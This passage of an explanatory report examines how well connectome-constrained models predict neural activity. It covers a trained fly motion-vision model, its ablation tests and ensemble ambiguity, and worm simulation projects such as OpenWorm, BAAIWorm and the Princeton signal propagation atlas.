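
The group also corrected some connections by hand. According to the paper's supplementary information, the reconstruction was missing part of the lopsided arrangement of synapses from Tm9 cells onto T5 cells, so the group inserted the arrangement from an earlier anatomical study. The correction used only anatomy, but it matters because the model's T5 cells partly depend on Tm9 to tell directions of motion apart.

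Because many neurons in the optic lobe do not spike, the model has no firing threshold of the kind in the Berkeley simulation. The voltage V of neuron i follows this equation:

τ_i × dV_i/dt = −V_i + V_rest,i + e_i + Σ_j w_ij × f(V_j)

Here τ is the time constant, which sets how quickly the neuron reacts, and V_rest is its resting voltage. The light signal, e, reaches only photoreceptors. The sum adds up the input from every connected neuron j. The function f gives the sending neuron's output, which equals its voltage when that is positive and zero otherwise. With steady input, the voltage settles at the total of the last three terms.

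The weight of each connection is a product of three numbers:

w_ij = σ × α × N_ij

N is the synapse count from the map. The sign σ is +1 for excitation and −1 for inhibition, and comes mostly from measurements of gene expression in each cell type. The unit strength α is the effect of one synapse and is learned during training. All connections from one cell type to another share the same α. Ten synapses from an Mi1 cell to a T4 cell therefore have twice the effect of five, but five synapses from Mi1 could be stronger or weaker than five from another type, Tm3.

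Cells of the same type also share a time constant and a resting voltage. One giant cell, CT1, counts as two types because its branches in different layers act almost independently, which makes 65 types for this purpose. The free parameters are thus 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 unit strengths, or 734 in all. Lappalainen and colleagues show how each assumption reduces the number:

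| Assumption added | Free parameters |
|---|---|
| Any neuron can connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Cells of a type share properties, and the wiring repeats in every column | 3,046,355 |
| Inputs come from no more than five columns away | 384,605 |
| Only the 604 type-to-type connections in the map exist | about 55,000 |
| Synapse counts set the relative strengths within each type-to-type connection | 734 |

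Repeating columns and short-range connections reduce the number of free parameters by a factor of about 5,700. Convolutional networks save parameters in the same way, by applying one small set of weights at every position. The detailed wiring in the connectome then reduces the number by a further factor of about 520. A brain region without repeating columns could still have few free parameters if its cells belonged to a modest number of types. For a model of the whole fly brain, the group estimates 38,835 free parameters, based on about 4,200 cell types.

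### Training on an animated film

Lappalainen and colleagues trained the model to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of movement at every point in a scene. They used 23 sequences from *Sintel*, an open-source animated film that computer-vision researchers use to test optic-flow software. The film is computer-generated, so the true movement in each frame can be compared with the model's estimates.

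The group converted the film to greyscale and reduced each frame to 721 brightness values, one for each column. They fed clips of 19 frames, about 0.8 seconds, to the simulated photoreceptors. A second, conventional network, the decoder, estimated optic flow from the current activity of 34 cell types. The decoder had no memory of earlier frames, so any comparison across time had to happen in the fly circuit.

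After each batch of clips, a procedure called backpropagation through time calculated how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. The computer then adjusted all the parameters slightly to reduce it. Training took about 250,000 of these rounds. The group also penalised resting voltages that left a cell type silent or made its activity grow out of control, so the neurons have some of the baseline activity that the Berkeley simulation lacks.

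The decoder has 7,427 parameters, ten times as many as the fly circuit. The predictions about fly neurons do not use the decoder's parameters, but those parameters affect how well the whole system estimates motion.

### How well the trained models match real flies

Several sets of parameters might solve the same task, so the group trained 50 models that differed only in the random choices made in training them. They compared the models' activity with findings from 26 earlier studies, focusing on the ten models with the lowest error on the task.

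Experimenters had established whether 32 of the cell types were ON or OFF. The median prediction of the ensemble was right for all 32, and the single best model was right for 30. Guessing would be right for about 16. However, this result is little evidence that training helped, because models with random parameters and the correct wiring also predicted these preferences accurately. This is probably because each inhibitory connection on the way from the photoreceptors reverses a cell's preference, so the signs of the connections along the path largely determine that preference.

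Direction selectivity is a harder test, and here training made a large difference. The ensemble correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the cells feeding into them have no preferred direction. It predicted direction selectivity in only 12 of the 19 cell types with asymmetric inputs, including all eight subtypes of T4 and T5, so its predictions did not depend on asymmetric inputs alone.

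The models also reproduced much of the mechanism. In the best group of models, T4 receives fast excitation from Mi1 and Tm3 and delayed inhibition from one side, mainly from Mi4 cells. This is close to Barlow and Levick's scheme. The researchers then silenced T4c's inputs in the model and compared the effects with an experiment in flies. Removing Mi1 abolished the response, removing Tm3 weakened it and removing Mi9 cells had no effect, all as in the fly. Removing Mi4 prolonged the response in the model but not in the fly.

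Biologists still disagree about whether T4 cells amplify responses to motion in their preferred direction as well as suppressing responses to motion in the opposite direction. Eyal Gruntman and colleagues recorded the cells' voltage and found only suppression, which matches the model. Some studies that used calcium imaging, a less direct measure of activity, found amplification as well.

The predictions for T5 are weaker. In many of the models T5 also responds to bright edges, and only three of its four subtypes prefer dark edges as they should. One referee suspected the decoder was the cause. It relies mostly on T4, so training may do little to correct T5's responses. The referee proposed withholding T4's output from the decoder to see whether T5 improved, but the group did not report that test.

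All 26 studies came out before the model, so none of these matches was a forecast. The clearest new prediction is that a cell type called TmY3 detects motion without input from T4 or T5. Two referees wanted an experiment to check it. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that their laboratories were computational, and that Michael Reiser's group at Janelia, in unpublished work, had found hints of motion selectivity in TmY3 but also of a more complicated picture. Predictions for TmY3 also differ among the 50 models, and in some it has no preferred direction.

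Cells that biologists have studied less are a tougher test of what wiring can predict. *Infrequent strong connections constrain connectomic predictions of neuronal function* (Currier and Clandinin, 2025) compared connectomic predictions with the visual responses of 91 fly cell types, whereas the trained model's test used 32 with known light preferences. Wiring predicted well whether a cell responded more to light or dark spots. But many models assume that larger neurons respond to larger parts of the visual field, and Currier and Clandinin told The Transmitter that this did not hold in their flies.

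Their results show that simple readings of the map can mislead, such as assuming that two cells with a shared input must do similar things. The trained model doesn't depend on those assumptions because it uses the whole network and can give each type of connection a different strength. It correctly predicted that Tm3 and Tm4 respond to a wider area than the other main inputs to T4 and T5, though these are some of the best-studied cells in the fly. Currier thinks that adding recordings to such models will improve them, and that the best predictions need both recordings and the map.

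### Removing the constraints one at a time

Lappalainen and colleagues tested which information the predictions depend on by training further sets of 50 models with parts of the connectome left out. These models had to learn the missing parts during training.

| What the model was given | ON or OFF | Direction-selective or not | Preferred direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, signs and synapse counts, with training | Good | Good | Good |
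| The same, but random parameters and no training | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Cell-to-cell wiring and signs, but no counts | Good | Good | Poor |
| Cell-to-cell wiring and counts, but no signs | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Signs and which cell types connect, but not which cells | Good | Poor | Poor |
| Only which cell types connect | Poor | Poor | Poor |

The pattern fits how the circuit works. A cell can detect direction only if its inputs come from different places, so the model needs the connections between individual cells. Whether the cell prefers upward or downward motion depends on which side excites it and which side inhibits it, so the model also needs the signs and strengths of those connections.

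The predictions also depended on knowing the cell types. When the group treated all four T4 subtypes as one type, and did the same for T5, the predictions were as good as before. But when they sorted all the cells into just excitatory, inhibitory and mixed, the predictions were about as poor as the untrained models'. These results are encouraging for work on other brain regions where biologists cannot yet tell very similar cells apart, but not for regions where they know little about cell types.

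The choice of task was just as important. At a referee's request, the group trained a version to reproduce its visual input instead of estimating motion, and it predicted the cells' responses no better than models with random parameters. Janelia's *Researchers combine the power of AI and the connectome* describes the method as needing the wiring and "a guess at what the circuit is supposed to do". Decades of experiments had made that guess easy for motion vision, but it is much harder for most of the brain. A model of the whole fly brain would need a set of tasks that covered most of what a fly does.

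Researchers can sometimes predict what a cell does from its wiring, without training a model on a task. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) traced which points in the eye feed into each of six optic lobe cell types that nobody had recorded from. The inputs form elongated patches at different angles, so he predicted that the cells detect the orientation of lines and edges. Laboratories had recorded visual responses from fewer than 20% of the optic lobe's 200 or more cell types at the time, so there is plenty of room for similar predictions. But Seung's method depends on a pattern that a person can recognise, and few circuits are likely to have one this clear.

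Clark and Fitzgerald describe an earlier model, optimised to estimate motion, that included only a small set of the neurons that feed into T4 and T5. It also separated into ON and OFF channels and learned realistic delays, and it resembled the fly most when trained with a lot of noise. Some features of the fly's circuit therefore seem to follow from the task and a rough outline of the anatomy, so a full map is not always necessary to reproduce them.

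These experiments lack a true control, which would be a trained network with the same sparseness and general statistics but without the fly's actual wiring. A referee asked how such a network would perform, and the group answered with the tests in the table, which remove information from the map but do not shuffle it. In the most relevant test, a model given only the information about which cell types connect had 11,593 free parameters and estimated motion only marginally better than the full model, which had 734. So the fly's exact wiring was not necessary for doing the task, only for doing it the way a fly does.

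### When wiring determines activity

Even with the full wiring and the right task, the 50 models did not all arrive at the same solution. When the group sorted them by how T4c responded to film clips, they found three clusters:

| T4c's preferred direction | Average task error |
|---|---|
| Up, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Down | 5.316 |
| None | 5.357 |

The error is the average distance between the estimated and true movement. The correct cluster has the lowest error, but it is only 0.4% lower than that of the cluster that gets the direction backwards and 1.1% lower than that of the cluster with no preference. Across all 50 models, those with lower error tended to have more realistic direction selectivity in T4, T5 and their inputs, with a correlation of 0.60. Task performance therefore helps rank models but cannot reliably identify the right one.

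The upward and downward clusters differ because of Mi4 and Mi9, which inhibit T4 from opposite flanks. In a real fly, Mi4 is an ON cell and Mi9 is an OFF cell. In the models that reverse T4c's preferred direction, these preferences are swapped, so a bright edge triggers inhibition from the wrong side. Anyone who measured T4c's preferred direction in a fly could discard the wrong clusters and so learn the preferences of Mi4 and Mi9.

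One referee considered this a potentially serious limitation, because choosing between the clusters requires recordings that may be hard to get in other circuits. Lappalainen and colleagues replied that the method at least narrows an enormous range of possibilities to a few that an experiment can tell apart. This is a good defence of the model as a tool for planning experiments, but it is less helpful if the goal is to emulate a brain from a dead animal's wiring, because nobody can record from that animal any more.

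In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) studied the same problem theoretically. They used an artificial "teacher" network to represent a real nervous system, and trained a "student" network with the same connections but different neuronal and synaptic properties to reproduce the teacher's activity. They found that the wiring often did not determine the activity of a network performing a given task. Recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity, and their theory indicates which neurons are most informative to record.

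Lappalainen and colleagues think the fly model does as well as it does partly because its connections are sparse. If each neuron has few partners, there are fewer unknown connection strengths and probably fewer ways to solve the task. They tested this with artificial networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. They removed different numbers of connections from these networks, copied the remaining wiring into new networks, and trained the copies on the same digits.

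When each network had 10% of the possible connections, the activity of matching neurons in the original and the copy had a median correlation of 0.85. At 80%, the correlation fell to 0.38. When the copies also received estimates of each connection's strength, with errors of up to 50%, the correlation was above 0.9 however sparse the networks were. The fly model is somewhere between these cases, because synapse counts give it relative strengths within a connection type but not between types.

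A referee noted that neurons in a dense network have almost the same partners, so two of them can swap roles without changing how the network works. A low correlation might therefore only mean that the experimenters had paired up the wrong neurons. The referee also noted that the high correlation with known strengths was weaker evidence than it looked, because the training rewarded the copies for keeping their strengths near the estimates. The group replied that biologists can identify real neurons by shape and gene expression as well as by connections, and dropped the case in which every neuron connects to every other. The simulation still supports the idea that sparse wiring helps, but the exact correlations may not carry over to a brain, particularly because these networks had no feedback connections.

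### Which way the ideas moved

Nearly everything that made the fly model trainable came from computer science, including backpropagation, PyTorch, the training film and the standard measure of error. Biology supplied the wiring, the signs of the connections and the cell types. The model mostly produced hypotheses about flies, such as a role for TmY3 and a prediction that neighbouring T4 cells excite one another to strengthen their response to motion across a wide area. The correlator is a computational principle from insect vision, but it came from behavioural experiments long before anyone had mapped the circuit.

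The trained model estimates motion much less accurately than a plain convolutional network. Lappalainen and colleagues compared it with five copies of such a network, each of which had 414,666 parameters and took two frames at a time as input. One referee noted that training the fly circuit had produced a small gain compared with the gap that remained. The group replied that they had used the task only to find realistic parameters, not to achieve accurate optic flow, and attributed the convolutional network's advantage to its larger number of parameters.

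That comparison used the fly eye's resolution, so both networks saw each frame of the film at 721 points instead of the original 446,464 pixels. The result shows that a developer who wanted to measure motion in video would have had a better option than the fly model from the start. It does not show how far the fly model is from the best optic-flow systems, because the convolutional network was a simple one that the group had built as a reference.

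Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that the more closely a model follows the connectome, the harder it is to train it to match an animal's behaviour or recorded activity. He also worries that a model forced to copy one animal's wiring exactly could miss general principles of computation.

Cowley's own method, knockout training, starts from behaviour. His team silenced different groups of visual neurons in male flies and recorded how the flies' courtship of females changed. They then trained a deep neural network so that switching off the corresponding units caused the same changes. They built the network before the fly connectome existed, and the connectome later confirmed some of its predictions.

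The tests by Lappalainen and colleagues partly answer Cowley. Removing the constraints on their model's connections barely improved its performance on the task and made its neurons less like a fly's, so keeping the fly's wiring did little harm in that case. But estimating optic flow is much simpler than reproducing courtship, and the convolutional network's better performance suggests that the model's overall design did limit its accuracy. That loss of accuracy is worth it to a biologist because each simulated cell corresponds to a real cell type, but an AI developer gains nothing in return unless the fly's design offers another advantage, such as lower cost or greater reliability.

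Researchers have begun to look for such advantages in the released models. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) studies how the fly network responds to a perceptual illusion and to adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause errors. *The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026) keeps all 50 models fixed, feeds them video from AI world models, which generate how a scene might unfold, and tests how well a linear classifier can separate the resulting activity. Neither paper uses the fly model as part of a working AI system. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) is closer to engineering because it bases a new image-processing network on fly wiring.

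If the released models show any advantage over convolutional networks, it will be hard to attribute it to the wiring. *FlyHack* (2026), which compares the two, notes that they also differ in their feedback connections, learned time constants, shared parameters, decoders and training schedules. Nobody can now recover which film clips the released models were trained on and which were held out for testing, so it isn't possible even to compare their accuracy on new clips.

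## Simulating the worm, where the wiring alone has not been enough

Modellers have had the worm's connectome for 40 years, and an ordinary laptop can simulate its 302 neurons. Yet nobody has built a simulated worm that does most of what a real one does. This slow progress needs explaining, because the fly models get much of taste and motion vision right with wiring, connection signs and a modest number of fitted values, and the fly's nervous system is hundreds of times larger.

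### From early models to OpenWorm

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published a model of how the worm crawls in 1991. Later that decade, groups in Oregon and Tokyo planned simulations of the whole animal but finished neither, according to a history of the field by OpenWorm, the volunteer project that became the best known of these efforts. A project at Hiroshima University got further in about 2004, when it simulated a worm that backed away when poked on the head. The group knew which neurons were connected but not how strongly, so they used machine learning to find strengths that produced the right reaction. A real worm may use quite different strengths to produce the same behaviour, which an essay in the magazine Asterisk (2025) calls a recurring problem in worm simulation.

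OpenWorm grew out of a new year's resolution to simulate the whole worm brain, which Giovanni Idili, a software engineer, tweeted on 1 January 2010. Stephen Larson, then a neuroscience student in San Diego, took up the idea, and by early 2011 they had a team. Two Russian researchers who had already built a simulated worm called CyberElegans soon joined them.

In the same year, David Dalrymple started a rival project, Nemaload, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He wanted to use light to stimulate and record neurons in living worms, then build the simulation from those measurements. He wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. He dropped the project within about two years.

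### What OpenWorm runs today

*The OpenWorm Project* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015) sets out two long-term aims. The simulated worm should behave so much like a real one, in a variety of environments, that a statistical test could not distinguish them. It should also be a faithful biological model, so that a laboratory could try an experiment on a computer before doing it on animals.

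The software has two main parts. One of them, a program called c302, generates the nervous system from a connectome and a choice of model neuron. It writes the network in NeuroML, a standard file format for describing neurons and their connections. The neurons can be as simple as leaky integrate-and-fire cells or as detailed as models with several compartments and individual ion channels, the proteins that let charged particles through a cell's membrane.

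The other part, Sibernetic, simulates the worm's body and the fluid or gel around it. It uses smoothed particle hydrodynamics, a method that represents matter as particles. At each time step, the program estimates the density around every particle from its neighbours, then adjusts the pressures so that crowded particles push apart and the fluid hardly compresses. OpenWorm extended the method to membranes and contracting muscle. When the two parts run together, neuron activity raises the simulated calcium level in muscle cells, which determines how hard each muscle pulls on the body.

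A February roadmap from OpenWorm (2026) describes a working simulation with 302 neurons, 95 muscles and about 100,000 particles. All the neurons are identical, with four kinds of ion channel modeled on recordings from muscle, and every synapse starts with the same conductance. Signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm cannot feel anything and does not respond to a tap on the head.

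The standard run simulates 15 milliseconds of the worm's movement. According to the roadmap, the speed, curvature and wave frequency of the simulated crawl are within 15% of a real worm's. But a crawling worm takes at least a second to complete one wave, so the frequency must have come from longer runs. In runs of more than two seconds, the computer runs out of memory while making the video, and the software for comparing the movement with that of real worms was broken.

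| Phase | What it would add | Target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automatic building and testing of the software, shared data | June 2026 |
| 2 | Estimates of ion-channel behaviour from AI models of proteins | June 2026 |
| 3 | 128 distinct classes of neuron instead of one | September 2026 |
| 4 | Senses, including touch, and signalling by neuropeptides | December 2026 |
| 5 | The pharynx (the feeding organ), intestine and egg-laying system | June 2027 |
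| 6 | All 959 body cells, in a public web viewer | None |
| 7–9 | Signalling inside cells, growth from larva to adult, males | None |

OpenWorm lists phases 1 to 6 as proposed or waiting for an earlier phase, and describes the last three as placeholders. Under this plan, the project will not begin to test its first aim properly until phase 4, because a worm without senses cannot respond to different environments. The second aim is even further off. Real worm neurons differ in their ion channels, so biologists cannot use a model with identical neurons to learn what happens when one type changes.

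### BAAIWorm closes the loop

The most complete worm simulation so far is BAAIWorm, which Lei Ma's team in Beijing published in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. It builds on OpenWorm's cell shapes, synapse models and three-dimensional body, adds senses, and fits the network to recordings of real worms.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe a network of 136 of the worm's 302 neurons. The modeling team's own summary, the National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, refers to all 302. The lower figure is probably right for the working model, since Zanichelli and colleagues also list expansion to the full network as remaining work.

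Each of the 136 model neurons is far more detailed than any in the whole-brain fly model. The team divided every cell into compartments less than two micrometres long and gave it ion channels chosen from 14 types. For five neurons, they checked the model's electrical behaviour against patch-clamp recordings, which use an electrode to measure a cell's currents and voltages. They gave each of the remaining neurons the values from whichever of the five had a similar function, so most of this detail is extrapolation.

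The team then adjusted the connections until the network's activity resembled calcium imaging of real worms. Calcium imaging uses a protein that glows when calcium enters a neuron, as it does when the neuron is active. The target was a table of correlations, which measure how closely the activity of each pair of neurons rises and falls together. The final fit had a mean squared error of 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the model was fitted to these same correlations, the error is weak evidence of how well it would predict anything new. The optimisation also did not have to match known neurotransmitters, so a connection that inhibits in the animal could excite in the model.

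The simulated worm moves through a gradient of food concentration, and the concentration at its position determines the input to its sensory neurons. Activity spreads through the network to 96 muscles, which bend a body made of 3,341 small tetrahedra. As the body moves, the concentration at its position changes, and the cycle repeats. The team calculated thrust and drag at the body's surface instead of simulating all the surrounding fluid, as Sibernetic does. That simplification makes the physics fast enough to run in real time at 30 frames a second.

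The simulated worm zigzags towards food, as real worms do. When the team removed the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions, the network's activity changed and the worm had trouble moving forward. But almost any finely tuned network would fail after such large deletions, whether or not its wiring was realistic. A better test would be to fit a control network with shuffled wiring to the same recordings and see whether the simulated worm still crawled towards food. Realistic movement is weak evidence by itself, since researchers have used a worm's connectome to drive a simulated fly's body.

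BAAIWorm's behaviour is limited to this one kind of movement, and its senses are simplified. Its biggest omission is plasticity, which neither account of the model mentions, although real worms learn easily. *From small brains to smart machines* (Liu, Zheng and Wang, 2026) describes how worms learn to avoid the smell of a harmful strain of bacteria after only four hours of exposure. A model with fixed connections could be fitted to worms before or after they learn this, but it could not reproduce the change.

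### Why 302 neurons are hard to simulate

As with the fly, modellers have to supply the signs and strengths of the connections, and a sign inferred from a neuron's genes can be wrong. For example, the temperature-sensing neuron AFD can inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases neuropeptides.

Measuring the connection strengths directly is slow because an experimenter can patch-clamp only about three neurons at once, and must first cut open the worm's tough outer layer and hold the animal still. Emmons (2024) notes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* that even the function of many worm neurons is still unknown.

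Most worm neurons also signal with graded voltages instead of spikes, as do many cells in the fly's visual system. In a spiking model, moderate errors in a neuron's inputs often have no effect because they don't change whether it reaches its threshold. In a graded network, every small error passes to the next cell, and the modeller has to know the whole curve that relates voltage to output.

Many signals bypass the synapses. The worm's genome encodes more than 300 neuropeptides, and OpenWorm's roadmap reports 31,479 possible interactions between neurons that release a peptide and neurons with a matching receptor, several times the number of synaptic connections. A neuron's role can also depend on the animal's state. Atanas, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-wide representations of behavior spanning multiple timescales and states in C. elegans*, recorded about 150 head neurons at a time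 in freely moving worms and found that some neurons changed which aspects of behaviour they encoded.

### Measuring where signals go

The best evidence on how far wiring predicts activity comes from a Princeton experiment reported in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The researchers activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time with a focused beam of light and recorded how the others responded. They used 113 worms, recorded each for up to 40 minutes and stimulated a neuron every 30 seconds. They used coloured markers in the cells to identify the same neuron in different animals. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head.

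Only 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, passed a strict statistical test for a reliable response. Pairs joined directly by a synapse or gap junction were more likely to pass than pairs further apart in the network. But for many directly connected pairs, the group was confident that no signal had got through.

A signal can also take indirect routes, so a fair prediction from anatomy has to include the whole network. Randi and colleagues built a model from the connectome, using synapse counts for connection strengths, gene activity to estimate their signs, and standard assumptions about timing. They stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the responses with those of real worms. Neuron pairs with large predicted responses did tend to respond more strongly in the worms. Over all pairs, though, the model's R² was below zero, which means its predictions were worse than giving every pair the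 average response.

The group then used a computer to find the best signs and strengths, still allowing connections only where the connectome had them. Agreement improved but remained poor. Wrong guesses about signs and strengths therefore could not explain the whole mismatch, at least in a model of this kind.

Signalling outside the synapses explains some of the rest. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides and some other slow-acting chemicals. Signals in the mutants matched the anatomy somewhat better. In 53 pairs of neurons, one signalled to the other in normal worms but not in the mutants, and these signals travelled about as fast as the others. One neuron, RID, activated three types of cell that the anatomical model predicted would not respond. The shortest wired routes to them depend on single synapses that appear in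 only one of four connectomes.

The atlas also gave better predictions of what the worm's brain does when nobody stimulates it. For each pair of neurons, the group calculated a kernel, k, which describes how the activity of neuron B follows the activity of neuron A:

B(t) = ∫ k(s) × A(t − s) ds

The integral adds up A's past activity, weighting activity from s seconds ago by k(s). A simulation built from these kernels predicted which neurons would be active together in resting worms better than raw synapse counts or the anatomical model did.

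The result may not hold for connectomes in general. The worms were immobilised, and their genetic modifications slowed them even when they were free to move, to about 0.02 millimetres a second instead of 0.15. Some of the mismatch may come from the model's assumptions about timing. Neuropeptides also spread by diffusion, which works well in an animal a millimetre long but may be slower and weaker in a large brain.

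The fly simulations have also not had such a hard test. Shiu and colleagues mostly tested yes-or-no questions about short pathways, whereas Randi and colleagues asked how strongly every neuron affects every other. The fly models might do just as badly on that experiment, but nobody can yet do it on a whole fly brain.

### Fitting models to recordings

Recordings might supply the numbers missing from the anatomy. *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* addresses the mismatch in the atlas by fitting a connectome-constrained model to recordings of stimulated worms. The model is a linear dynamical system, where each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of other neurons' activity a moment earlier, plus the stimulus and some noise. The connectome limits which weights can differ from zero, and the recordings set their values. Other evidence also suggests that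 the wiring helps once recordings are available. In one whole-brain dataset, models that used the connectome predicted the activity of neurons hidden from them better than models without it.

Other groups model only part of the nervous system. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates about 15 neurons that control crawling, with input from more than 100 others, and fits them to whole-brain imaging. The model reproduces the seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and backing up, and lets researchers compare the roles of gap junctions and chemical synapses. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) covers the whole animal in less detail. It links the wiring to a model of the body and uses the combined model to trace pathways from sensation to movement.

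Some of the newest work hardly relies on the wiring. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) predicts a worm's movements from recordings of its neurons. Each experiment records only some of the neurons, which makes it hard to learn a model of all of them. The researchers therefore assume that each neuron's activity is independent of the others' once the behaviour is known. This assumption is useful for predicting movement, but it leaves out how neurons affect each other, which an emulation has to copy.

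Quilee Simeon and colleagues went furthest in this direction in *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System* (2024). They trained standard artificial networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the next moment of neural activity, without using any wiring data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the predictions remained accurate for about 20 seconds, and each doubling of the data cut the error of one type of network by a factor of about 1.57. If that trend continued, predicting about two minutes of activity would take roughly 8,400 worms. This estimate is very rough because it extends the trend to 30 times the existing data. Even if the trend held, the result would be a simulation, not an emulation, in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, because the artificial network has no parts that correspond to synapses.

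### Proposals to stimulate every neuron

Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, argue that only systematic stimulation can show how each neuron's output depends on its inputs. They compare the task to simulating a microprocessor, which requires a list of the transistors and an input-output rule for each one. Biologists have the list of neurons. To find the rules, Haspel and colleagues would stimulate neurons singly and in combination while recording all the others, and pool the results from many worms. The finished model would have to reproduce the worm's behaviour in conditions it had not been fitted to.

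They argue that cheaper methods, which only watch a nervous system, are not enough. Many different sets of neuronal properties can produce the same activity, so ongoing activity makes it essentially impossible to work out how neurons affect each other. This argument counts against BAAIWorm's method of fitting correlations. It also counts against the hope in the Asterisk essay that machine learning could extract every cell's electrical properties from enough whole-brain imaging, unless the imaging includes plenty of stimulation.

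The number of combinations is a problem for the proposal. At the Princeton group's pace of one stimulus every 30 seconds, stimulating every possible pair of 300 neurons once would take about 370 hours, roughly five times as long as all the recordings of normal worms in the atlas. Stimulating every triple would take about 37,000 hours. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the project is expected to need thousands of hours, which is enough for all the pairs but not all the triples. The wiring could reduce the number of combinations by showing which neurons share a target, but it is a less reliable guide because neurons also signal outside synapses. The experiments would also have to cover different states, such as hunger and sleep.

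The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* describes a related plan by Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT. Deng would supplement the wiring data with the chemical signature of each connection and imaging of the whole animal as it behaves.

### A failed approach, or too little data

Sceptics can still make the argument that Movshon based on the worm in 2012, because modellers still have no working simulation of it. Forecasts by people close to the work were also much too optimistic. Deng himself concludes that a wiring diagram does not contain enough information to simulate a brain, and Randi and colleagues' results support that conclusion for the worm.

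Defenders of the approach say nobody has tried it properly. The Asterisk essay, whose author is working on a worm simulation, argues that OpenWorm and Nemaload began too early, when the tools for recording a whole worm brain either did not exist or were not ready. The markers that identify each neuron by colour date from 2021, and the atlas from 2023. Zanichelli and colleagues also blame missing data, and add that no organisation brought together the experimenters and modellers.

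OpenWorm also had little money. It raised $121,000 on Kickstarter in 2014 and relies on volunteers and small stipends for junior researchers. Its roadmap estimates that phase 1, which almost all later work depends on, would take about 133 hours, less than a month for one full-time programmer. None of the five tasks had a named owner. The project is therefore very weak evidence about whether worms can be simulated.

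But money alone would not have been enough. The European Union gave the Human Brain Project about €1 billion from 2013, and the project did not reach its goal of simulating a human brain. With more funding, OpenWorm would have had better software but would still have lacked the same measurements. The evidence is strong that wiring plus reasonable guesses cannot simulate a worm. The evidence on whether wiring plus thorough measurements can is much weaker, because those measurements have only begun. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) still describes the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved, though it notes that some features of the wiring, such as highly connected hub neurons, predict which neurons are active together.

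### What the work has produced, and who uses it

The clearest result is software for other biologists. c302 and Sibernetic are free to use, and OpenWorm's Connectome Toolbox puts more than 30 worm datasets into one format, including synapses, neuropeptide links and the Princeton atlas. Volunteers have also converted electrical recordings of worm neurons into standard formats. OpenWorm now plans to reuse ion-channel models from BAAIWorm, which borrowed from OpenWorm earlier. The difficulty of simulating the worm also helped inspire the focused research organisation, a new kind of institution for projects too large for a university laboratory.

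Emmons used updated connectomes to sort the worm's nervous system into ten communities of neurons that roughly match types of behaviour, and to suggest functions for cells that nobody had studied. Like most results from the fly models, these hypotheses are useful to biologists but not to engineers.

Researchers have long hoped that work on the worm would improve AI. The 2018 project overview *OpenWorm* mentions the idea that feedback between body and senses might help AI systems learn from less data. Haspel and colleagues hope that the worm's basic computing elements could inspire AI that uses far less energy. Liu and colleagues list features of the worm's nervous system that AI could borrow, such as sparse connections, feedback loops and chemicals that adjust how strongly neurons respond. They point to worm-inspired networks for machine control and image classification that they consider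 more robust. But engineers already use sparse networks, feedback loops and adjustable gain, and finding such general features doesn't require a worm simulation. The best-known AI methods with a link to the worm, liquid networks and neural circuit policies, did not come from OpenWorm or BAAIWorm.

No AI developer appears to have put OpenWorm's software, BAAIWorm or the Princeton atlas into a working product. The nearest examples are academic demonstrations. *Innate Orientating Behavior of a Multi-Legged Robot* (2024) connects a simulated worm nervous system to a walking robot, and *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) runs a worm model on one of Intel's brain-inspired chips. The second could help chip designers, because a small, well-described network is a convenient test.

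As with the fly, more methods have passed from AI to biology than from biology to AI. Simeon and colleagues used network designs from AI, including the transformer, to predict worm activity. OpenWorm has released a prototype that uses large language models to check and constrain its simulations, and phase 2 of its roadmap relies on AI models of proteins to estimate how unmeasured ion channels behave.

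## Connecting the models to simulated bodies

In the fly models of taste and vision, an experimenter feeds in a stimulus and records which neurons respond. The response has no effect on the next stimulus, whereas a living fly changes what it sees, smells and feels with every step. Modellers who want to reproduce behaviour therefore have to connect the brain to a body in a simulated world, as BAAIWorm does for the worm.

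Engineers call this arrangement a closed loop. Each turn of the loop has four stages:

1. Sensors on the simulated body detect something, such as sugar under a foot, and activate the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model runs for a few milliseconds.
3. The activity of the motor neurons determines how hard each muscle pulls.
4. A physics engine, which is software that calculates how objects move under gravity, friction and contact, moves the body. The sensors then detect something new.

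Existing software can handle the second and fourth stages. The first and third are harder, because the modeller has to know which neuron serves which sensor or muscle, how fast a given stimulus makes a sensory neuron fire, and how much force a given firing rate produces.

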